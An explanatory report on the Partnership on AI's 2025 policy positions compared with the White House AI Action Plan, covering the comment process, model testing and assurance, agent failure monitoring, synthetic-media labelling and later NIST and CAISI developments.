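# The Partnership on AI and the 2025 White House AI Action Plan

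## The federal request for comments and the record of PAI's reply

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that brings companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations together to write guidance on artificial intelligence. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a planned statement of federal AI policy should include. It published the statement on 23 July 2025 as "America's AI Action Plan". PAI reportedly replied to the request, but no text of its reply has been found. In June 2025 PAI published a comment on the government's AI research plan, and in July it published an assessment of the finished Action Plan. Together, these two documents give a fairly full picture of what PAI wanted from the federal government that year.

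### From executive order to 10,068 comments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's main executive order on AI. The new order made it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan.

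The call for comments came two weeks later, on 6 February. It was a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a federal agency asks for views without having to adopt or answer them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued it through NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on computing and networking. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) sets out the terms. Respondents could write about any AI policy topic. The agencies' suggestions included chips, energy and export controls, as well as subjects closer to PAI's work, such as open-source development, technical and safety standards, the workforce, international collaboration and the "assurance" of AI outputs (testing, auditing and other checks that give outsiders grounds to trust a system).

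Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. Every response had to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". The agencies promised only to consider the comments.

By 18 March the number of comments had passed 8,700, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. Officials had not yet reviewed them for release, so outsiders could read only those that companies and industry groups had posted themselves. NITRD (2025) released the full set of 10,068 responses on 24 April, after its staff had removed duplicates, submissions that did not answer the request, and proprietary or sensitive personal information.

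The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy, used AI to sort all the responses and published its counts in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, about 93%. Over nine in ten of these individual responses were very short and had no policy substance, and around 95% dealt with AI and copyright, often out of concern for artists. IFP treated the 721 responses from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas, and it extracted 4,784 recommendations for a searchable database, aiactionplan.org. The database condenses the responses heavily. For example, it lists three recommendations from a joint comment by the Open Source Initiative and the Apereo Foundation.

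### A match and proof of influence

These numbers matter when judging whether a particular organisation shaped the Action Plan. A reader can find matches, where the Plan contains something the organisation also asked for, by comparing the two texts. Establishing influence, where the Plan contains something because the organisation asked for it, requires further evidence, such as a draft that changed after a meeting, an official who credits the source, or a proposal that nobody else made.

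The last of these is rare in a file of this size. IFP grouped 605 recommendations under evidence of AI risks alone, and many of them asked for standard evaluations, incident reporting and a well-funded body of government experts to test models. Of the recommendations that named a part of government to carry them out, about 8% named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, or the AI Safety Institute inside it. In June 2025, PAI asked for continued support for both. If the Plan gives NIST work to do, PAI can fairly count that as a match, but so can many other respondents. The "without attribution" sentence makes it even harder to trace a match to any one respondent, because it let the drafters use comments without citing them.

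### What PAI is and for whom it speaks

A coalition of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions founded PAI about ten years ago. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft provided its initial funding through multi-year grants, according to its website. By June 2025 it had nearly 130 partner organisations in 15 countries. Its partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Associated Press, UNICEF and the worker organisation United for Respect.

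Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy supplied 47%. The board chair, Jerremy Holland, directs AI research at Apple. The two members who joined the board in 2025 were Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. The steering committee for PAI's policy work includes staff of Microsoft, IBM and Apple and the heads of civil society groups such as WITNESS and Data & Society, according to Partnership on AI's *Public Policy* page.

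PAI nevertheless describes itself as neither "an industry or trade group nor an advocacy organization", although it says it aims to inform policy and tells governments what it thinks they should do. It differs from a trade association mainly in that it does not speak for its members. In its research-plan comment, the Partnership on AI (2025) stated that the contents came from PAI and did not reflect the view of any particular partner.

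Without that rule PAI could hardly comment, because its partners disagree on basic questions. Two of them, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and OpenAI, filed their own replies to the Action Plan RFI within a day of each other. CDT is a civil liberties group whose chief executive sits on PAI's policy steering committee.

CDT (2025) asked that NIST keep developing voluntary AI standards, with civil society properly involved, and that those standards cover present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as well as chemical or biological threats. It said federal agencies should assess and test their own AI systems, and should give notice and a right of appeal to people affected by high-risk systems. It also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers against companies that sell AI systems unfit for their purpose or deceive customers about what the systems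 can do.

OpenAI (2025) warned against too much regulation. It counted 781 AI-related bills in US states that year. It proposed a voluntary arrangement in which companies would share information with the federal government and receive, among other things, liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. It also asked the government to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material and to use export policy to spread American AI abroad.

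In their comments, CDT and OpenAI both give the federal government a role in developing technical standards for testing advanced models, and both want American open models to be available. But CDT asked for enforcement against AI companies, while OpenAI asked for protection from liability, and neither request should be attributed to PAI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found a similar split across the responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, they classified all 10,068 with a language model and read 45 closely. They concluded that industry put innovation, competitiveness and overriding state law first, while civil society put equity, accountability and democratic safeguards first. Half of the sixteen large technology companies in their close reading are PAI partners, so PAI has members on both sides of this split.

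CDT also cites a 2024 PAI article on involving affected people in AI development in the part of its comment where it urges agencies to consult the public about their AI systems. PAI's work therefore reached the government's file through a partner, whether or not PAI sent anything itself.

### The missing March comment

If PAI replied to the Action Plan RFI, its comment should date from 15 March 2025 or earlier. The comment's exact date, form and recommendations are unknown. It might have drawn on PAI's guidance for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), its framework for synthetic media, or its research on AI agents (which carry out tasks with limited human direction), but this is only a guess.

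PAI's own publications contain no sign of a March filing. On 30 July 2025, the list of policy submissions on PAI's website had nine entries going back to October 2021. Two were from June 2025 (the research-plan comment and a reply to a European Union consultation), and the next most recent was from June 2024. No post on PAI's blog from 28 January to 26 March, or from 10 April to 12 June, announces a comment on the Action Plan. PAI does not refer to an earlier reply in the research-plan comment, and when it assessed the finished Plan in July, it pointed readers only to that comment.

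PAI's lists are incomplete, which weakens that evidence. A later version of the submissions list, from PAI's website in May 2026, omits the research-plan comment, which certainly exists. The July 2025 list omits a 2023 reply to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and a 2022 reply to the Federal Trade Commission, both of which appear on the later version. A March comment could also have been left out.

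Searching the government's file by name does not settle the matter either, because some comments are filed under unexpected labels. Officials filed the comment of the AI Alliance (2025), which promotes open-source AI, under a number, and that of AI Progress (2025), a coalition concerned with copyright, under the name "Avoq". A PAI comment could be under a similarly unexpected label. PAI is not among the 45 respondents whose comments Carvão and colleagues read closely, and Just Security's overview of prominent replies does not mention it, but both covered only a small selection.

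PAI could be confused with the Partnership for Public Service (2025), a separate nonprofit concerned with the federal civil service. That organization submitted a comment on 13 March 2025 and calls itself "the Partnership" on its website, so a "Partnership" among the respondents may not be PAI.

PAI's silence is slight evidence against a March filing, since it publicised both of its submissions that June, but it does not show that PAI filed nothing. Until a text is found, no position can safely be described as PAI's advice on the Action Plan.

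### The research-plan comment and the July assessment

PAI's fullest statement of what it wanted from the federal government in 2025 was its response to a second RFI, which concerned the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan rather than the Action Plan. The strategic plan sets priorities for federally funded AI research over the next three to five years. OSTP and NITRD issued the RFI on 29 April and closed it on 29 May, receiving 332 responses, far fewer than the Action Plan drew. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the agencies wanted to hear how the previous administration's 2023 plan could be "rewritten" to keep the United States ahead of the world.

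PAI's main request was that the government keep all nine strategies in the 2023 plan and update them for new developments. The strategies cover subjects such as the safety and security of AI systems, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and international collaboration. PAI argued for keeping them because they reflected agreement between the two parties, balanced AI's opportunities against its challenges, and rested on research from many disciplines with support across industry, academia and civil society.

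The first reason best suited PAI's audience. The 2023 plan built on versions from 2016 and 2019, and the 2019 version came from Trump's first term, so PAI could present continuity as something other than loyalty to Biden. CDT had used the same approach in March, when it based its case on executive orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020. The obvious weakness in both cases was that the administration had begun its second term by revoking Biden's AI order and was asking for a rewrite in the research-plan notice.

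Nine more recommendations followed the main one. Three were about how the government should fund research in general. The other six proposed changes to individual strategies, covering agents, open models, assurance, labour, the compatibility of rules between countries, and the ethical and social effects of AI.

The research-plan comment is good evidence of PAI's views in the spring of 2025. PAI wrote it in its own name, for the same White House office that was then preparing the Action Plan, and based it on research it had already published. It cannot substitute for the March comment, though, because the two RFIs covered different subjects. The Action Plan RFI covered regulation, procurement, export controls and any other government action on AI, while the second covered what research the government should fund. A call for federal research funding on a subject therefore doesn't show that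 PAI had asked in March for a rule on it. Some of PAI's concerns also barely appear in the research-plan comment. For example, none of its ten recommendations deals with labelling synthetic media, on which PAI had its own framework.

The agencies stated in the Federal Register (2025) that replies to the Action Plan RFI would also inform the research plan, but they did not say that replies to the research-plan RFI would inform the Action Plan. The research-plan RFI closed almost eight weeks before the Action Plan came out, so OSTP staff could have read PAI's research-plan comment while they were still drafting, though nothing on record shows that they used it.

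PAI published its other main statement, the article *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, on 28 July, five days after the Plan's release. PAI welcomed the Plan's support for open models, AI evaluations and workforce research, but found gaps in the independent checking of private AI systems, safeguards against risks such as false outputs, and the Plan's approach to international cooperation.

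## Testing and independent checking of AI models and agents

PAI published detailed voluntary guidance for companies on testing AI models almost two years before the Action Plan came out, and it judged the Plan's safety provisions partly against that guidance. In 2025 PAI asked the federal government for things that companies were unlikely to provide on their own, above all research on testing agents and support for independent checks.

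### How PAI's guidance works

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is for model providers, the organisations that develop foundation models. A provider selects a model type and a release type on PAI's website and receives a list of practices for that combination. PAI opened the first version for public comment on 24 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. Experts from Meta and Microsoft worked on it with civil society groups and academics, according to Partnership on AI (2023).

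PAI distinguishes three types of model. Specialised models do a narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music. Advanced models include chatbots, voice and image generators, and scientific models that someone could misuse for a biological or cyber attack. Frontier models go significantly beyond the current state of the art. A provider that is unsure which type its model belongs to should choose the more capable one.

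Releases come in four types. Open access lets anyone obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Restricted access lets people use the model only through a service the provider controls. The other two types are closed development inside an organisation and research releases that demonstrate a technique.

PAI classifies a model as frontier if the answer to any of four questions is yes. One question compares the model with the current state of the art, so a model can lose its frontier status when competitors catch up, even if it hasn't changed. Another is whether the provider lets the model execute commands or act directly in the real world. Read literally, that question makes every AI agent a frontier system, even one that runs on an ordinary model. This is a demanding standard now that people use agents to shop and manage email.

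Each list covers the stages from early research to the period after release, as well as wider effects such as pay for data labelers. The Partnership on AI (PAI) separates "baseline" practices, which it considers the minimum, from "recommended" ones that go further. In November 2024, after the public comments, PAI added advice for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them.

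### An example: a frontier model with open weights

If a company plans to publish the weights of a model well ahead of anything available and selects "frontier" and "open access", PAI gives it no checklist. PAI instead advises such providers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and to consider open availability later. In practice, the company has to start with the checklist for frontier models under restricted access.

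That list begins before training, when the company should forecast what the model will be able to do and write a "pre-systems card" setting out its plans for training data, testing and safety evaluations. The company should start with a smaller version, test it for risks and fix problems as it scales up. PAI also recommends a written "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop.

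Before release, the company should test the model and give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to do the same. It should commission red teaming, in which independent experts try to make the model misbehave. It should publish the model's "key ingredients", such as its architecture and the computing power used in training, unless doing so would be dangerous. It should try the model in limited, experimental settings before a full launch, and then control access with measures such as identity checks, usage limits and content filters.

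After release, the company should monitor the model, report critical incidents to regulators and partners, and have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring it.

The demands on a specialised model with open weights are much lighter:

| Stage | Specialised model, open weights | Frontier model, restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Scan for new risks; security in line with the model's low general risk | Forecasts, a pre-systems card, small-scale trials and full security from the start |
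| Before release | Internal evaluation; safety features that users cannot easily remove | Internal and external evaluation and red teaming; controls on access |
| After release | Light monitoring of user feedback, as a recommended practice only | Continuous monitoring, incident reports and rules for withdrawal |

PAI's caution about open frontier models comes from the last row. A company can suspend a model that runs on its own servers, but PAI points out that once the company has published the weights, it cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. Usage limits and identity checks stop working for the same reason. The restricted stage is therefore the company's only chance to learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model.

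PAI is less clear about when that stage should end. It says open access may become viable "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated", but it does not define "adequate" or say who should judge. The company also chooses its own category at the start. PAI acknowledges in the same guidance that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge", so a company that wanted an outside assessment might struggle to get a good one.

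### What PAI asked for in 2025

Partnership on AI (PAI) set out its requests to the federal government on testing in *Response to Request for Information*, its June 2025 comment on the research plan. In its newest request, PAI asked the government to name the robustness and reliability of agents as a research priority, because existing methods for testing language models do not adequately measure an agent's cost or reliability.

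A conventional test scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. An agent works through a task in many steps, often using other software, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Two agents may also complete the same task at very different cost because one makes far more attempts. A single score for correct answers doesn't show where an agent went wrong or how much it cost to run.

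PAI argued for federal support of assurance on economic grounds. It said that many companies consider it important to assess their systems but are under "immense pressure from their shareholders" to launch, and that start-ups and smaller firms do not always have the resources for thorough assessments. PAI gave no figures for either claim, though both are plausible. It asked for research on the full range of methods, from benchmarks to audits and certification, and named two unsolved problems: how to make evaluations reproducible across the many uses of generative AI, and overfitting, where a model does well on a test without having the general ability that the test should measure.

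PAI also said that some tests belong in government facilities, because federal data is sensitive and red teaming can expose weaknesses that threaten national security. It therefore backed the National Science Foundation's (NSF) programme of testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems in realistic conditions.

PAI asked for continued support for NIST, the AI Safety Institute, the institute's consortium of outside organisations and the international network of similar institutes. It cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to identifying and managing the risks of AI systems, as proof of what consultation can achieve. NIST had developed the framework with many outside groups, and other jurisdictions had since emulated it.

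PAI did not ask in the comment for a law requiring companies to undergo audits.

### What the Action Plan contains

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) closely matches several of these requests. Under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", it directs NIST, the Department of Energy and the NSF to support the science of measuring AI models. The Department of Energy and the NSF are also to invest in testbeds involving "broad multistakeholder teams" in fields such as farming, transport and health care. The Commerce Department is to convene the consortium, renamed the NIST AI Consortium, to work on measurement. CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June, is to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to discuss evaluation methods.

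The White House acknowledges that developers of the most advanced models often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), control and resistance to attack. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for risks such as cyberattacks and assistance with chemical or biological weapons. It would do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but the Plan does not require developers to take part.

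Like PAI, the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the proposals on interpretability and evaluation, and CAISI's role in setting standards.

PAI and the White House align less closely on incidents. In its guidance, PAI asks frontier developers to notify regulators of critical incidents and suggests that they contribute data to shared tracking projects. It also co-founded a public database of AI incidents. The White House focuses on incident response. It wants AI included in the standards and playbooks of teams that deal with cyberattacks and encourages the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, but it does not give developers a general duty to report failures.

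The White House calls secure AI development "a core activity of the U.S. government", but its two recommended actions on assurance concern only the government's own systems. It recommends that the Defense Department refine its frameworks for responsible and generative AI, and that the intelligence agencies publish an assurance standard for themselves. Neither action would help a hospital or a small business judge a product it was considering buying.

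The Plan does not mention AI agents. The closest passages concern a Defense Department proving ground for autonomous systems and the automation of the department's workflows. General research on evaluation could still benefit agents, but nothing in the Plan corresponds to PAI's specific request.

The two sides differ most clearly over the Risk Management Framework. The White House instructs NIST to revise it to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction appears in a section on free speech, whose stated aim is that AI bought by the government reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". In its guidance, PAI treats related subjects as part of responsible development and asks frontier providers to test for fairness, assess effects on human rights, and measure energy use and carbon emissions. PAI did not mention the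 instruction in its July assessment, although it had praised the framework weeks earlier.

### Assurance for private systems

In its assessment of the AI Action Plan, Partnership on AI (PAI) found that the Plan lacked independent checking of the private systems that individuals and businesses use. Closing this gap would take an "independent AI assurance ecosystem", in which outsiders check systems for safety, security, transparency and other qualities, partly with methods that NIST was already developing. PAI also found too little in the Plan on hallucinations, where a model presents false statements as fact, and on anthropomorphisation, where people treat an AI system as if it were human. PAI was studying the relationships people form with "personlike" systems.

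PAI argued that independent assurance would encourage businesses to adopt AI, framing the proposal in terms the administration might accept. The White House had blamed slow adoption partly on distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards".

The administration argues for lighter rules because AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It believes the United States is in a race that private companies will win if the government leaves them room. The Plan quotes Vice President Vance's argument that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a highly promising technology. The Plan tells agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for theories of liability that unduly burden innovation.

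This only partly answers PAI, which had asked for public support rather than compulsory audits. The point about incumbents is consistent with PAI's own observation that small firms struggle to pay for assessments, since compulsory audits without public help would probably burden those firms most.

In March 2026, PAI reported in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that demand for independent assurance was low. It said that companies deploying AI do care about risk, but that the market has yet to mature, partly for lack of clear regulatory expectations. If that is right, a purely voluntary market may stay small without the kind of rules the administration is trying to limit. Public research funding would improve testing methods without giving many companies a reason to pay for testing.

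*Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, which the testing company Resaro produced with PAI, describes buyers who have no reliable, independent way to know whether an AI system will perform as promised, and sellers of good systems who cannot credibly set themselves apart from sellers of weak ones. Resaro has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the problem is a familiar one in markets where buyers cannot easily judge quality.

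More auditors would help only if buyers could trust them. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, also from March 2026, says the assurance system can work only if assurers are impartial, competent and professional.

### Federal testing since the Plan

According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results in procurement or other decisions. Chinese companies developed all three models, so the reports give American businesses little help with the American products they are most likely to buy. The NSF has funded testbeds in agriculture, transport,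 disaster response and other fields, much as PAI had hoped.

NIST renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, ten months after the White House used the new name in the Plan. FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump. NIST announced that the group will keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its agenda still includes safety. One of its six task groups will restart work on chemical and biological security, and another will draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its intended use.

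A third task group, which works with the intelligence agencies' research arm, will look for ways to remedy misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models. The consortium will therefore study misinformation even though the White House wants the word removed from the Risk Management Framework. The group's work also addresses some of the gaps that PAI identified in July 2025, but its stated goal is to improve intelligence analysis rather than to protect consumers.

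According to NIST, the consortium's members in October 2026 included PAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The consortium, which PAI had asked the government to support, has therefore survived, though with a different emphasis.

On 17 February 2026, about seven months after the Plan, CAISI launched a programme to promote industry-led standards for agents, openly developed protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that adoption could stall without confidence in agents' reliability. NIST asked for public comments on agent security and planned listening sessions on what was holding back adoption in particular sectors. The programme's guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*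 (2026).

This partly meets PAI's request of the previous June. The research so far is mainly about security, such as confirming which agent is acting and on whose authority. PAI had asked about reliability, which includes mistakes that better identity checks would not catch, such as an agent booking the wrong flight when nobody has attacked it.

A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Wilson Center reports that Anthropic's partners had flagged ways around the company's safeguards. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", published by Lawfare in October 2026, notes that the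 order disclaims any licensing requirement but concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Early access resembles the outside testing that PAI recommends for frontier models, and the episode with Anthropic shows that the government will act on what it learns. But early access is a poor substitute for assurance as PAI uses the term, because customers cannot have much confidence in tests whose terms and results they never see. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

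### Detecting agent failures in real time

PAI has continued its own research on agents. Its September 2025 paper, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, starts from the difference between producing text and taking action. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have spent money or disrupted an important process before anyone looks. PAI therefore wants developers to detect failures as they happen, in addition to testing agents before release.

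This extends the monitoring already included in the foundation model guidance. However, PAI found that customers in the assurance market request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. That is a serious gap for agents, because their failures in planning or in using other software may go unseen without it.

Monitoring also faces a technical obstacle, because a monitor needs a record of what the agent did. According to Partnership on AI, the study *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that the software frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need. A company that wants to supervise its agents may therefore lack the data to do it.

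*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, July 2026) says major regulators and developers now agree that safe use of agents requires real-time monitoring. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Banks and health care organisations are nevertheless putting agents into critical functions, and no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring them at that scale.

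## Labelling and detecting AI-generated media

PAI began working on synthetic media (images, audio and video made or altered with AI) in 2019 and published voluntary guidance on it in February 2023. It mainly wants honest companies and creators to disclose the synthetic media they make. In the Action Plan, the White House addresses the much narrower problem of forged evidence in legal cases, and wants courts and investigators to catch people who hide their use of AI.

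### Builders, creators and distributors

The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) sets out separate duties for three groups. Builders supply the tools. Creators, who range from film companies to hobbyists and satirists, use them. Distributors include newsrooms, which mostly publish their own material, and social media platforms, which mostly host what others post. One company can belong to several groups.

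PAI asks builders to publish rules for the use of their tools and try to enforce them. It also asks them to give users a way to disclose AI content, and to do their best to embed signals in the tools' output. Builders should keep fakes as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", though these two goals are hard to meet together.

Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when viewers would otherwise misunderstand what they are seeing. They should also explain how they obtained informed consent from the people shown, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work.

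Distributors should disclose synthetic content when they are confident they have detected it. Newsrooms should make sure that the people shown have agreed to publication, even if they had already agreed to the content being made. Platforms should look for harmful synthetic media and label it, show it to fewer people or remove it.

PAI does not audit or certify anyone against its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which the framework's website describes as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". But PAI required every supporting organisation to publish a case study on how it had applied the framework.

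### Visible labels and machine-readable signals

PAI uses "direct disclosure" for anything an audience can see or hear, such as a caption, a spoken notice or a logo stamped across a picture. "Indirect disclosure" means signals inside the file that software reads. Watermarks can be either, since some are visible and others are patterns in the pixels that only a detector can find.

The main standard for indirect disclosure is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing tool attaches a record of the file's origin and later changes, then signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. Adobe's Content Credentials combine such a record with an invisible watermark, which helps because a screenshot doesn't include the record. PAI acknowledges that making any of these signals durable is an open research problem.

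Platforms need the hidden signals to apply visible labels. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), PAI's analysis of the first eleven case studies, reports that TikTok said more watermarking and provenance data from builders would greatly help it detect and label AI content. The dating app Bumble said that C2PA would solve its problems detecting fake profile pictures, but only if the whole industry adopted it. Until then, a file with no signal could be genuine, come from a tool that adds none, or have lost its signal.

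### An election video in South Africa

In May 2024, weeks before South Africa's general election, a political party released a video of the national flag burning without disclosing that it had made the video with AI. Voters were outraged and the president called the video treasonous, according to Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, which summarises a case study by the nonprofit Code for Africa.

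If everyone had followed the framework, the builder of the AI tool would have embedded a signal in the video. The party, as the video's creator, would have added a visible notice and would have needed to consider consent if the video showed a real person, such as a rival candidate. A broadcaster would have labelled the video clearly enough that no reasonable viewer could mistake it for real footage. A social media platform could have read the builder's signal and added its own label, even if the party had not added a notice.

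The platform is therefore a second safeguard, but it depends on the builder. In its case study, Code for Africa called for full disclosure of all AI-generated or edited content, and for better training and updated policies in newsrooms. PAI concedes that these steps could not have stopped the party from making or sharing the video, but argues that a label could have reduced the backlash. This is plausible but untested. Viewers would have learned from a label that nobody had burned a real flag, but many may have objected to the image itself.

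### What the 18 supporters reported

Ten supporters published case studies in March 2024, and PAI published one of its own. Five more case studies followed in November, and Google, Meedan and Code for Africa published the last ones.

For a BBC documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, the filmmakers replaced interviewees' faces with synthetic ones to protect their anonymity without spoiling the interviews for viewers, according to Partnership on AI (2024). The narrator explained this at the start, and a caption repeated it whenever an altered face appeared. CBC News in Canada considered the same technique for crime victims but rejected it. Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* cites concerns about how audiences perceive synthetic media and about the subject's privacy. CBC was also dissatisfied with how little responsibility the software provider accepted. The framework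 gave both broadcasters questions to consider but did not prescribe a decision.

Meta used labels on a much larger scale. In May 2024 it began marking posts "Made with AI", but the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had posted it. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new label is more accurate but gives viewers less information, because it can appear on both a retouched holiday photo and a wholly invented news event.

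Other supporters had similar problems. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* reports that many people take an AI label to mean the content is false, and that creators often do not know they have used AI. Google's research considered two other side effects. When some content carries an AI label, people may assume the rest is authentic. As fakes become more common, a dishonest person can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend".

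These case studies are good evidence that particular problems exist and of how organisations reasoned about them. Meta, for example, had little to gain from inventing a story about its own faulty label. But the studies are weak evidence that the framework works, because each organisation chose its own subject and level of detail, nobody checked the accounts independently, and there was no comparison group. Some of the most useful findings also lack detail. For example, PAI attributes the claim that most AI edits are cosmetic to "one organization" and gives no figure. Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge that companies often use voluntary frameworks to put off regulation. They present the required case studies as a partial remedy, since outsiders can hold a company to what it has published.

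### PAI's recommendations by June 2025

After the second round of case studies, PAI proposed focusing prominent labels on "material" uses of AI, meaning those that change what a viewer would believe. PAI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* gives examples such as election content and videos of people saying things they never said. Colour correction would usually not count, but changing a politician's skin colour would. PAI also wanted platforms to use consistent symbols so that people learn to recognise them, and suggested that NIST could run the process for agreeing on them.

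Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) published their final list of 30 recommendations in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* on 17 June 2025, five weeks before the Action Plan. They asked for information about the origin of all media, including authentic material, and for consent even when creators use publicly available images of real people. They also asked AI builders to remove child sexual abuse material from training data. Labels do little against such material, because the harm begins when someone creates it and offenders have no reason to disclose it.

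Only nine of the 30 recommendations are addressed to policymakers, even in part, and five of those concern public education or research. Only one calls for regulation. It says governments must consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media about elections, including ways to debunk fakes during the "silent periods" before a vote, when some countries restrict campaigning. PAI addressed it to policymakers worldwide, not specifically to US policymakers.

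### Forged evidence in the Action Plan

The Action Plan's passage on synthetic media deals with the legal system. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial archive copy, the White House is concerned that fake evidence could deny justice to both plaintiffs and defendants. It recommends three actions:

- NIST should consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.
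- The Justice Department should advise agencies that decide cases to explore a deepfake standard similar to a draft federal rule of evidence, Rule 901(c).
- The department should comment formally on any deepfake rules proposed for the federal courts.

Under draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls an item an AI fake must first produce enough evidence to support that claim. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not genuine.

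This overlaps with PAI's earlier request that builders keep synthetic media detectable by forensic methods, and with one of its case studies, which concerns evidence. The company Truepic worked with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine, using authenticated images that could support prosecutors, according to Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*. Truepic's method authenticates a picture when someone takes it, whereas a forensic examiner looks for signs of forgery afterwards. Courts could use both methods, but the Plan covers only forensic examination.

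The passage leaves out most of what PAI wanted. The White House proposes no visible labels, shared provenance standard, election disclosure rules or consent requirements, and no programme to teach people how to interpret synthetic media. PAI did not object publicly. Its July assessment does not discuss synthetic media; the closest it comes is a remark that India, Brazil and Germany feel strongly about content moderation. PAI had not asked for labelling in its research-plan comment, and the contents of any March comment are unknown.

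### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, was already law when the White House released the Action Plan. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* describes as a significant expansion of the agency's authority over deepfakes.

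The Act shares an aim with PAI's framework, which listed non-consensual intimate content among the harms it should reduce. Congress went further than PAI by giving platforms a legal duty instead of voluntary guidance. But the Act applies only once someone publishes an image or threatens to. It does not require builders to clean their training data or to embed signals in what their tools produce.

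### Detection and the courts since the Plan

By August 2026 NIST had planned its forensic guidelines and designed a "Deepfake Challenge Kit", which lets examiners practise testing detection software on sample media. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes the kit as educational "rather than a rigid, final test", so it is not yet the benchmark the White House suggested. NIST had also announced a request for information about how forensic examiners work, but had not published the request.

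Detectors commonly do well on the kinds of fakes they were built to find but badly on newer ones. To address this in the planned tests, NIST wants developers to train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones. The test material should include "dirty" evidence such as low-quality surveillance footage and videos that social media platforms have compressed.

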